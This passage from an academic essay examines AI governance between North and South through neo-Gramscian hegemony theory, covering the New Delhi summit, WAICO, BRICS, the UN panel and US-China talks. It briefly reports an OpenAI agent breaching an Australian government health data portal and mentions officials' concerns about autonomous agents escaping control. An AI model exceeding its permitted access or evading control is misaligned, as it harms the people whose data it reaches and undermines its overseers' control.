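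Southern states plainly won no concession on binding rules. Kratsios told the delegates that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI", and the United States then endorsed the declaration. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) infers that the United States may accept voluntary international cooperation. 9DASHLINE's *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* reports that some critics go further and say the declaration's reliance on industry-led measures makes self-regulation by the large technology companies look more legitimate.

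The companies contributed two voluntary promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that made them, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI. They promised to publish anonymous statistics on how people use their systems and to improve testing in neglected languages and cultures. Open Future objects that the first promise treats the spread of AI as a natural event for governments to measure afterwards, when they could be deciding where it is needed, but accepts that the second addresses a real problem.

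That second promise is the closest the firms came to meeting a southern demand. Before the Paris summit, young advocates from eight southern countries and the United States had asked for work on language bias, in Podar, Baffour and colleagues' *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*. Gramsci would have expected a concession like this one, which costs the companies little and may well earn them money. A model that works in Hindi or Swahili has more customers, and Anthropic said at the summit that India had become its second-largest market.

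Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained to Fortune that the official outcome left out child safety, national security and loss of control, even though participants had discussed them in the corridors with greater urgency than ever.

India's AI summit admitted far more people than earlier summits but still limited some groups' participation. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives 600,000 recorded participants, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley. But civil society groups were absent from the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the big technology companies attended, and the dates clashed with Chinese New Year and the start of Ramadan. India made these choices, so if this was exclusion on behalf of northern firms, it was carried out by a southern government that had its own reasons to please investors.

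### What India gained

The sums were large, though much of the money was Indian. India's electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, pledged $210 billion between them, but Reliance's pledge covers seven years and Adani's runs until 2035. Microsoft spoke of $50 billion by 2030 for the whole Global South, while Google announced two funds of $30 million each. Foreign companies invest in India because they expect a return, and some would have done so without a summit. India gains data centres and jobs from this investment, but not control over the chips or the leading models.

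On the sidelines in New Delhi, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of semiconductors and reduce dependence on China. This looks more like trasformismo than anything else that happened there, because the Indian government joined an alliance led by one of the two powers a month after the AI Now Institute described it as projecting itself as a leader of technological non-alignment.

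It is unclear whether India could have refused. It had reason to worry about its chip supply, because Washington's short-lived diffusion framework of January 2025 had put partners like India in what Kratsios called a "second tier". However, there is no public record of a threat, and other countries have stayed out. The Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, had not signed as of March 2026, according to Open Future. India may have joined because it needed American chips and shared American worries about China, which would make this an ordinary bargain between unequal partners.

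States could easily refuse to endorse the AI Impact Summit declaration because it is not binding, so other governments have no reason to punish those that stay out. South Africa and Nigeria are both missing from the list of endorsers in the copy that an Indian embassy published.

### "Sovereignty" as a product

The term "sovereignty" is a close modern parallel to Cox's example of self-reliance. In *Beyond Impact Lingo*, Deshmukh and Samdub (2026) recall that the term came out of anticolonial struggles, and they accuse the "empires of AI" of taking it over. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), which compares AI with the history of oil, describes companies that sell "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models to governments. Governments that buy these products risk letting the companies define sovereignty.

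Kratsios presented the American version in New Delhi, saying that real sovereignty means owning and using the best technology available for the benefit of one's people, and that complete self-sufficiency is unrealistic for any country. He said of American companies' infrastructure, "They build it; it's yours." To help buyers, he announced new programmes at American lending and trade agencies, a World Bank fund, a scheme to fit foreign companies' products into American systems, and technical volunteers from the Peace Corps.

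*What Does Sovereignty Mean, Anyway?* explains that governments like India's usually take sovereign AI to mean the ability to decide who gets computing power and on what terms, whoever made the chips. The American version leaves out the possibility that a country owns a data centre but still depends on a foreign company for the model that runs in it, or on a foreign government for permission to use that model. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, told the summit that every organisation needs access to the "turn-on and turn-off button". Washington later showed that it had such a button when it suspended all access to two of Anthropic's models. Alanoca and Okolo conclude that for governments that build on proprietary systems they cannot audit, sovereignty becomes "a marketing opportunity".

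This is the best evidence in the New Delhi record that an idea was absorbed, but it has limits. Sovereignty never had one agreed meaning to absorb. Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026) reports that nobody at the summit could agree on what it meant, although almost everyone opposed control of AI by a few companies. A government that buys Microsoft's sovereign cloud may also fully understand what it is buying. The German Marshall Fund's *Going Big on Applied AI* describes India's approach as "managed interdependence" and leaves open whether it will lead to real independence. Kratsios was also right that no country can build everything itself.

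The larger difficulty for the hegemony thesis is that the American government was using the absorbed idea, "sovereignty", to sell chips, cloud services and models. In the same speech, it attacked international governance and the concern with safety. This could be part of a hegemonic project, but one based on exports, which would not need frontier-risk governance.

Deshmukh and Samdub argue that the words are still useful because the summit forced technology companies to justify themselves in a new way, by the needs of ordinary people. If a company has promised to serve farmers, farmers' organisations can now try to hold it to that promise. Whether this gives them lasting influence or is absorbed, as Cox says hegemony absorbs challenges, depends on whether domestic groups are organised enough to use it.

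### Kenya's seat

Kenya is an obvious case to examine for co-optation because it is the only African member of the international network of testing institutes. Trasformismo means absorbing opponents, and Kenya's government was not an opponent, having backed both the Bletchley and the Seoul texts before it joined. If the seat defused any opposition, it would have to be inside Kenya, for instance among the workers who label data for foreign AI companies. Their government's place in a technical network gives those workers no obvious reason to stop complaining.

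Kenyans also recognised without northern prompting that AI could be dangerous. A bill drafted in 2023, the year before the network began, would require licences for AI and robotics, and "human safety and security" is one of its five principles. According to Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, the bill was still pending when they wrote, and critics find it too narrow and weak on enforcement.

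No African country had an AI safety institute in 2025, so Kenya belonged to a network of institutes without having its own. A member in that position can learn how others test models, but it can hardly challenge their results. The network's change of name offers a small test of influence over the agenda. Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact Rethinking AI Governanc* (2026) reports that Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist who sat on the UN's advisory body, told a session in New Delhi that politics explained why the name now refers to measurement instead of safety. Britain and the United States had already made similar changes at home, so the new name suited them regardless of Kenya's view.

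Kenya has gained no binding rules from the network, but neither has Canada or Singapore, because the network has no power over companies. Critics often omit this comparison. If richer members can't change a firm's behaviour either, Kenya's lack of power there is a weakness of the network, and calling it co-optation explains little. Kenya differs from richer members in resources, since they can pay for their own laboratories.

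Podar and colleagues asked northern governments to help set up safety institutes in the South, with a feasibility study within six months and implementation plans within two years. They argued that the North would benefit too, because agreements that leave out the South look neo-colonial and fewer countries will comply with them. A follower of Cox would read this as an offer of legitimacy in return for inclusion. But the advocates made specific requests, and whether they were co-opted depends on whether those requests are met. A Kenyan institute with its own budget and early access to new models would be a real concession. A decision by the network to test models in Swahili because Kenya asked for it would be a smaller one, but a seat alone is too little to show either co-optation or concession.

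### An African definition of AI safety

African researchers have also tried to change what "AI safety" means. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), Segun, Adams and colleagues define it as covering security, ethical, social, economic, environmental, technical and existential risks from frontier models. Bletchley's programme would cover only a small part of this definition. Lourino Chemane, who leads work on Mozambique's national AI strategy, told the session in New Delhi that his country sees safety as "the protection of people, not only systems".

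The 25 researchers took their framework from the North. They sort the dangers into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk, the three headings of the International AI Safety Report, which they call the gold standard. But they chose their own examples. Under malicious use they discuss facial recognition cameras in Zimbabwe and Uganda, false audio clips in Kenya's 2022 election, and deepfakes that made the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region worse. They also list "external influence" as a risk, a heading that officials at the Bletchley summit would recognise, and describe American and Chinese investment in African cloud services as something of a digital land grab. Those officials probably would not have included Microsoft and Huawei under that heading.

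Southern researchers have taken a northern idea and added what they found missing, which is the reverse of what development agencies did to self-reliance. The African Union had already set out its own approach in its AI strategy of July 2024, which is also non-binding. Okolo and Raji say the strategy sorts risks differently from the EU and includes risks to African values, such as the loss of native knowledge.

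Segun and colleagues propose a policy that puts the human rights of the most vulnerable first, an African AI Safety Institute, public education about AI, an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly safety forum under the African Union. They found that only 26.8 per cent of the African states measured had taken concrete steps on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Most of the plan therefore depends on African governments, so it would be unfair to blame the North alone if it fails.

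The agenda is still only a demand, but it records what a group of African researchers wanted in 2025, so later outcomes can be compared with it. If northern funders pay for the language tests and the forum but nobody mentions the land grab again, critics will have a documented case of co-optation. Critics will have to admit that the South changed the international agenda if the International AI Safety Report or the testing network takes up foreign control of African infrastructure as a safety problem.

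### Southern reasons to fear frontier AI

If the hegemony thesis is right, southern support for frontier-risk governance comes from accepting northern priorities. The most developed southern case for taking frontier risk seriously rests on other reasons. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) expected, within five to ten years, systems that could match or outdo people at economically valuable work. They argue that such systems would do most harm where states are weak, conflicts frequent and exports dependent on cheap labour.

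Abungu and colleagues describe six dangers. One is economic. Many southern countries have developed by selling inexpensive labour, in factories or call centres. If AI does the work more cheaply, northern companies will move it home, the southern countries will lose income, and the gains will go to the countries that own the AI. In war, autonomous weapons would make fighting cheaper for those who start it, and foreign powers already supply drones to the factions in Sudan. Authoritarian rulers could use AI to watch dissidents without relying on police officers who might disobey. Abungu and colleagues also fear mass manipulation, the further subordination of southern cultures, and a system that acts against its makers' intentions and kills a great many people.

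The argument about trade is stronger than the one about manipulation because it has a clear mechanism and follows established work in economics. The manipulation argument relies on surveys in which people in countries such as Brazil and India trust AI more than people in richer countries do, and on lower average education. But trust may come from good experience with technology, and a correlation between schooling and belief in scientific misinformation is weak evidence of how people would respond to persuasive AI.

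Abungu and colleagues' most important argument is that the best time for southern governments to influence the technology is while northern companies are still developing it. A southern government that passes a law against a dangerous model can't do much to enforce it, because users can reach the model through a VPN and the data centres may be abroad. This gives southern governments a reason to care about frontier governance in particular, since attention to AI in general would not address the problem. They recommend expert groups on highly capable AI, national policies that address it, and coalitions of like-minded countries to press the companies and western governments.

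A critic might argue that Abungu and Iradukunda's institutional ties could count as co-opting the elites of peripheral countries, one of the five marks on Cox's list. Abungu was a doctoral student at Cambridge, affiliated with its centre for the study of existential risk, Iradukunda was at Harvard, and a Canadian think tank published their paper. But Abungu also coordinates his own research programme, the ILINA Program, and wrote the African agenda with 24 others. One of the pair's six warnings is that AI will entrench the hegemony of western cultures, which makes it hard to accuse them of absorbing the western outlook.

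The accusation of co-optation is also somewhat disrespectful. When Geoffrey Hinton says that AI might kill everyone, his opponents dispute his reasons. If they attribute the same view in a Kenyan or Rwandan scholar to a northern scholarship or employer, they are not treating that scholar as a colleague with reasons to answer. Critics who do this in the South's defence end up accepting southerners' opinions as authentic only when they match their own.

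A careful neo-Gramscian can say that southern governments consent to hegemony without implying that they are foolish or dishonest, because the term describes the effect of their agreement. Gramsci never thought that consent required people to be fooled. Workers who supported social democracy had good reasons to want the pensions and shorter hours they got, but their support still helped to keep factories in the hands of the owners. In the same way, Abungu and colleagues could be right about every danger, and southern governments that followed their advice could still lend authority to institutes and summits in which others make the decisions.

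That is a good reply, but it means southern agreement is no longer evidence for hegemony, because reasonable people who can consent to an unequal order for good reasons would also consent to a fair one. The neo-Gramscian has to look for evidence in what follows from the agreement. If a coalition of the kind Abungu and colleagues want won a say in whether a company may train or release a model, the firms would have lost something vital because of its members' fear of frontier AI. If it won only a study group and a paragraph in the next declaration, the neo-Gramscian would have a much better case.

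## Counter-hegemony: China, BRICS and the United Nations as alternatives

Southern governments that cannot win such a say at the summits could look for it elsewhere. China has founded an AI organisation whose members are mostly southern, the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and several newer members) have issued a joint statement on governing AI, and the UN has created a scientific panel and a forum open to all its members. Supporters present each as fairer than arrangements led by the G7, and they may be right, but a fairer arrangement can still leave the existing order in place.

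### What would count as counter-hegemony

Counter-hegemony means the ideas, institutions and alliances that people build to replace the existing order rather than gain a better place in it. It corresponds to Gramsci's war of position. In AI, the existing order is one in which a few companies own the leading models, decide when to release them and sell access to everybody else. A counter-hegemonic project would therefore have to try to change who owns and directs the technology. Leslie and colleagues' proposal for a global public utility under democratic control would qualify.

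Rivalry between great powers doesn't qualify as counter-hegemony, because a challenger may want to lead the existing order without changing it. Before 1914, Germany competed with Britain at sea and wanted more colonies, but it didn't object to colonial empires. Bargaining doesn't qualify either, because a government that asks for cheaper chips or a seat on a committee accepts that others decide who gets them.

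Bargaining can still become something more ambitious. In the 1970s, Third World governments proposed a New International Economic Order at the UN. Seeking higher prices for their raw materials was bargaining, but the proposal would also have given them more control over multinational companies, and so changed who ran part of the world economy. But Cox thought change had to begin inside countries, so for him an agreement among governments would not be enough, however radical its wording.

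### China's plan and its organisation

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before his government backed the British declaration at Bletchley. The initiative, which China (2025) later submitted to a UN commission on science and technology, describes AI governance as a common task that concerns the fate of all humanity, and gives development and security equal weight. Britain used much the same language at Bletchley. If presenting a national project as humanity's is a sign of hegemonic ambition, China shows it too.

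China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a permanent body in July 2025, and on 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. Five more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists three others in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, bringing the total to 37. The list, which does not include India, has sixteen countries in Asia (counting Russia), thirteen in Africa, five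 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, examined the WAICO agreement article by article. The organization may deal only with civilian AI. It is supposed to match supply with demand among its members, train people, bring national rules and technical standards closer together, and encourage open-source development. A council of all the members takes decisions by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of those present and voting. With 29 members, a quorum would be 20. If only 20 attended and all of them voted, 14 votes would carry a decision (Magliveras gives 13, which is just under two-thirds). China would have one vote and no veto, which is more equal than the weighted voting at the IMF and the World Bank.

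WAICO's funding may matter more than its voting rules. Members will pay dues according to the contribution classes of the UN's Universal Postal Union, but WAICO can also accept contributions from other governments, companies and individuals if the council approves. China is likely to have the most influence however the council votes, because the headquarters are in Shanghai and no other member has an AI industry of comparable size.

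WAICO is also fragile so far. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, at which point two members would make a quorum. Magliveras warns that WAICO would then amount to a bilateral arrangement, and that its future is in doubt unless many more countries ratify. SESEC reported after the first wave of signatures that China and its partners had not yet settled the organisation's leadership.

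None of WAICO's functions would change who owns AI. Its members get no say in whether a Chinese company trains or releases a model. Matching supply with demand will mostly mean connecting countries that need AI with companies that sell it, many of them Chinese. The American export programmes that Kratsios announced in New Delhi have the same purpose.

WAICO also shows most of the features Cox identified in organisations that serve hegemony. A leading power proposed it and gathered lesser powers around it, and its work would help spread that power's technology. Xi presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that he also promised 5,000 training places over five years for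 people from developing countries, which a critic could describe as co-opting their elites. The same features are just as easy to find at Bletchley, and they prove little in either case, but a critic who counts them against Britain has to count them against China too.

The strongest argument that WAICO is more than a rival club is its support for open-source AI. A university in Addis Ababa, for example, can run and alter an open model without asking permission. That would change who directs some uses of AI, which is more than the summits have achieved. However, the university still needs chips, and the model's developer still decides whether to publish the next one. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice.

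African governments have reason to ask the same question, since Segun and colleagues' warning of a digital land grab covered Chinese as well as American investment. Kenya, Mozambique and South Africa have nevertheless joined WAICO. Kenya, like Brazil and Indonesia, had also backed the Bletchley Declaration. These governments appear to be taking what each order offers rather than choosing between them, which is sensible bargaining, not counter-hegemony.

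Chinese and foreign accounts differ over how WAICO relates to the UN. China Economic Review, relaying the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes it as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and the founding agreement provides for convergence with the UN's process. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, Yao (2026) of Fudan University in Shanghai dates the latest stage of AI governance from China's 2025 action plan. Western histories usually begin at Bletchley, and either starting point treats one country's initiative as the event to which others respond.

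### BRICS: an old word returns

At their Rio de Janeiro summit in July 2025, BRICS leaders adopted a Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence. They wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance. Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026) reports that at their next summit, in New Delhi on 12 September 2026, they committed to implementing the statement. BRICS has no permanent secretariat and cannot bind its members, so implementation depends on each government.

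In the 140-point text reproduced in *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026), BRICS leaders supported a "reformed multilateral system" and "greater representation in global governance". They were bargaining for a better place in the existing order. On AI, they asked for wider access and for safe, reliable systems, and they praised both India's AI summit and China's Shanghai conference.

They also called for a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem". Cox used self-reliance as his example of an absorbed idea, and here southern governments use it themselves. Mint lists the related projects: a shared repository of digital public infrastructure, pilot schemes, and a feasibility study for a high-speed network linking the members. A network that didn't depend on northern companies would be a material capability, but the project listed is only a study. *Brics bets on AI, startups as India pushes innovation-led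 growth agenda* (Abrar, 2026) reported that the proposed BRICS fund for start-ups was still only a concept.

Abrar's interviews suggest that some Indian business leaders would welcome such projects. The head of an investment firm saw an opportunity to build AI products for the wider Global South, and the president of an electronics industry association wanted India to become the South's "trusted technology bridge". Both plans assume that private companies will go on owning AI. Ruy Mauro Marini, a Brazilian Marxist, used the term "subimperialism" for countries such as Brazil that depend on richer economies but dominate poorer ones. Patrick Bond, a political economist based in South Africa, has applied the idea to BRICS. It fits the plan to make India a bridge rather well, because India could charge other Southern countries for access to technology.

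BRICS members are also divided over where to cooperate on AI. Of the ten named in *BRICS Declaration 2026*, seven had joined WAICO by early August, but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had not. India joined Pax Silica, the American-led chip alliance, in the same year that it chaired BRICS, and the Emirates will host the AI summit in 2028.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's two AI bodies have the widest membership and the least power. Governments agreed to create them in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the UN General Assembly adopted their terms of reference in Resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from every region, who serve three-year terms and are independent of governments and companies, according to NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*. Yoshua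 Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair it. Governments discuss the panel's findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Dialogue includes the states that, by the UN's 2024 count, were outside all the main initiatives.

Neither body can make rules. The panel's role is scientific, as Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* notes, and Magliveras observes that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty on AI. He blames the UN's weakness for leaving room for new organisations such as WAICO. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". But he was there to welcome an organisation devised by one of those countries, and the UN has no means of preventing a few countries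 or companies from governing AI.

The panel has nevertheless documented the ownership of AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, and a full report is due in 2027. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, and companies from these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Ressa went further in remarks quoted in Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*, saying that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits." This is close to what critical theorists argue, but the panel she co-chairs can only advise.

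The panel also warned that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and Bengio said science could not rule out catastrophic harm. These warnings count against the view that frontier risk is a northern preoccupation. A neo-Gramscian might reply that Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report and could have carried its concerns into the UN. That is possible, but the panel has 39 other members, and it also dealt with neglected languages, children's safety and the slow spread of AI in poorer countries. The simpler explanation is that experts from many regions looked at the evidence and found the danger credible.

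Most countries, including some rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the newest models. Their governments can now consult a body that doesn't belong to a company or a summit host, and unions or campaigners can quote its figures on concentration. They gain better arguments, which Gramsci would have valued as part of a long war of position, but they don't gain a laboratory or the power to delay a release.

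### Is China northern?

The panel's figures make the word "northern" difficult to use. If the North is defined by wealth and colonial history, China belongs to the South, as its government insists. China is also outside the North if the term refers to the alliance that signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. In the production of AI, however, China belongs with the United States. The two countries hold nine tenths of the computing power in the panel's sample, and all other countries share the rest. By this measure, the Netherlands is closer to Kenya than to either of them. The measure is imperfect because it counts machines by location, and Chinese companies also rent computing power in other countries.

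Supporters of the hegemony thesis can classify China in several ways, but each has a drawback. If they call it northern, their bloc includes both China and the United States, which are in a bitter contest over chips. If they call it southern, they have to explain why a southern state builds frontier models, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and describes the risks in similar terms. The term "frontier states" would reflect ownership more accurately, but it would make Britain and France, which hosted two of the summits, secondary players, and the thesis would lose much of its connection with colonial history. "Northern" is still a fair description of who organised the first two summits, but a poor one of who owns the technology.

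China's claim to speak for the South should be treated with similar care. Thirty-six other governments have signed its agreement, so many evidently want what it offers, but India, Nigeria, Egypt and Mexico had not signed by early August. China's interests also differ from those of most members, because it sells AI and they buy it. A government in Togo that wants cheap models can agree on a good deal with a government in Beijing that wants export markets, but their interests conflict over price.

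### A directorate of two powers?

If the main divide is between two frontier powers and everyone else, Washington and Beijing might set the rules together and leave other states to live with them. Their September 2026 summit in Washington seemed to point that way. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with talks in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Americans called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Beijing kept the term "artificial intelligence" but said it respected the American wording.

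Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, mentioned autonomous agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors as proposed subjects. Britain had chosen the same dangers for the Bletchley summit, but by September 2026 frontier risk had become a matter for bilateral talks between the United States and China.

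Other countries have an interest in what the US and China decide. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government health data portal. With a bilateral channel, neither government would necessarily warn Australia of such an incident, let alone Kenya. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. The experts VOA consulted expected this kind of notification, not a comprehensive system of governance.

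The dialogue continued into November. Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent had announced its start and expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI, and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). The promise is useful if both governments keep it, but it restrains only them. It also lies outside WAICO's remit, which excludes military AI.

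Other events that month pointed away from joint rule. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in foreign data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said the United States had to stay ahead. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Chinese officials still said that the UN should have the central role. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that chips and export controls remained in dispute and that the two presidents expected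 to meet again in Miami in December.

This resembles the hotlines and test bans of the Cold War more than a directorate. The Cold War rivals agreed to avoid an accident and went on competing. Being the one country that Washington consults about frontier risk greatly raises China's status, but within the existing order, and it may make Beijing less inclined to overturn that order.

The Cold War also shows how talks between two powers can lead to rules for other countries. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and most of the world eventually accepted a treaty that allowed only five states to have them. An agreement to keep dangerous models away from "non-state actors" could develop in the same way if the United States and China began to decide which other countries, companies or universities may have them.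 Many southern governments might accept such limits out of a reasonable fear of catastrophe, as they did with nuclear weapons. They would then be consenting to a frontier-risk regime that China had helped write, though China might no longer count as a southern country by then.

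## Testing the hegemony thesis against rival explanations

If Washington and Beijing decided who may have dangerous AI models and most other countries agreed, a neo-Gramscian would see hegemony. But other theories of international relations also expect a few powerful states to write the rules, so evidence supports the hegemony thesis only if it fits that thesis better than it fits the alternatives. Three of these alternatives are well established in research on other issues.

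### Three rivals

Realists think states compete for advantage because no world government protects them. A state may refuse a deal that makes it richer if a rival would gain more from it. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions of this view. In the first, international organisations merely reflect the distribution of power. In the second, powerful states use these organisations by designing rules that favour the outcomes they want or by exerting informal influence. Neither version requires weaker states to think the rules are fair.

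Liberal institutionalists start from interests that states share. Two governments may both want to prevent an accident but not trust each other's promises or know what the other is doing. Institutions help by providing information and making cheating easier to detect. Cooperation is easier in small groups, since ten governments form 45 pairs that might distrust one another, while a hundred form 4,950. The group must also include the states that host the developers, or its rules will have no effect. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues along these lines in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for a British defence think tank. He wants a separate, narrow process for the most severe risks, starting with the countries that have the expertise, and says any cooperation "realistically needs US buy-in". On this view, the group leaves out states such as Bolivia or Togo temporarily, for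 convenience.

Nathan Sears based his proposal for existential security on securitisation theory, which scholars in Copenhagen developed in the 1990s. In their account, declaring something a threat to survival justifies exceptional measures only if the audience accepts the declaration. A declaration that does not lead to such measures is merely an attempt at securitisation. The theory does not address whether the danger is real.

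The table shows what each theory predicts about the AI summits. These predictions are reconstructions, and supporters of any theory might reasonably change an entry.

| | Hegemony thesis | Realism | Liberal institutionalism | Securitisation theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitations | Close allies first, then enough southern governments to make the project look universal | Allies, and any rival too dangerous to leave out | A small group with every state that hosts leading developers, widening later | Governments and agencies that can act quickly, often behind closed doors |
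| Binding rules | Rules that concede secondary matters and protect the bloc's vital interests | Only rules that cost the strongest states less than their rivals | Few at first, more once states can check compliance | Unusual powers or restrictions, justified by the emergency |
| Firms' behaviour | Leading firms support the project and help to run it | Firms serve national strategy, or governments make them | Firms share information and accept rules that also bind competitors | Firms give up some freedom to security agencies |
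| Leading state's commitment | Lasting, with sacrifices to keep others' consent | Ends when restraint helps a rival | Lasts while cooperation brings benefits the state cannot get alone | Rises and falls with belief in the threat |

The hegemony thesis claims that particular governments consented to a particular project, and if they did, there should be evidence of it. This claim can be tested even though, as a follower of Cox might point out, his critical theory as a whole was never a tool for forecasting. The rival theories can also be true together. For example, a hegemonic state might securitise AI in order to lead others. A test can therefore show how much each theory explains without identifying a single correct one.

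### What exclusion is worth as evidence

Critics often point out that the early summits left out most southern states. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly such an observation supports one theory over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first theory is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that exclusion has a probability of 0.9 if the hegemony thesis is true and 0.8 if liberal institutionalism is true. Observing exclusion would then multiply a reader's prior odds in favour of the hegemony thesis by 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. A reader who thought the two theories equally likely would raise the probability of the hegemony thesis from 50 per cent to about 53 per cent. Exclusion may still be unjust, but it barely helps to choose between these explanations.

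An observation is far more useful for testing the theories when they disagree about how likely it is. If, again with invented numbers, the leading state's open rejection of the project has a probability of 0.2 under the hegemony thesis and 0.6 under realism, the ratio is 1 to 3. After seeing that rejection, a reader who began at even odds between the two would give the hegemony thesis a probability of 25 per cent.

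Collecting more examples of exclusion helps less than it seems to. Ten observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125 to 1, combine to give about 3.2 to 1, but only if they are independent. If the same officials drew up ten guest lists for the same reason, the ten lists provide little more evidence than one.

The lack of binding rules is also weak evidence, because neo-Gramscians, realists and institutionalists can all explain it. Only a securitisation theorist should be surprised, since governments that believed in an emergency would have taken exceptional measures. The American order that suspended access to two of Anthropic's models in 2026 comes closer to such a measure, but it didn't come from a summit. Britain's invitation to China is stronger evidence. Institutionalists would have insisted on it, whereas a northern bloc had no obvious need for a rival at its founding meeting.

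### Vance in Paris

The American change of course is the hardest evidence for the hegemony thesis to explain. Under President Biden, the United States backed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, founded a testing institute and chaired the network of such institutes. On 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office, Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety".

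Roll Call's transcript of the speech, *Remarks* (2025), shows that Vance not only changed the subject but also promised to keep American AI "the gold standard, worldwide". He said that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips. He invited other countries to copy America's light regulation, and said that the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments increasing pressure on its technology companies. He also warned them against buying from authoritarian states. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) notes that, near the end, he allowed that not all concerns about safety should "go out the window".

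Vance also said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, politicians should ask whether the regulation would benefit the people or the incumbent. Kratsios repeated this argument in New Delhi a year later. A hegemonic state usually defends the ideas that make its leadership look like a service to everyone, but Vance was casting doubt on one of them.

American business was divided. Richards (2025), a policy director at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift". Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. If the leading firms had been pursuing a common project through the American state, at least one of them no longer controlled it.

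### Two refusals, two sets of reasons

The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, "apparently for contrary reasons", according to the Law Gazette. The US government gave no official explanation, but CSIS reports that the Americans disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. According to a Times report cited by RUSI, US officials had stipulated beforehand that the text should not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN.

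If that report is right, the strongest state got only part of what it asked for. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada refers to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and lists environmental sustainability among the signatories' priorities. It omits existential risk, but the French organisers had their own reasons to drop it, so the omission doesn't prove American influence. France and India evidently preferred publishing a text without the American signature to meeting all of Washington's terms. This counts against American leadership of the summit in any sense, including the realist one.

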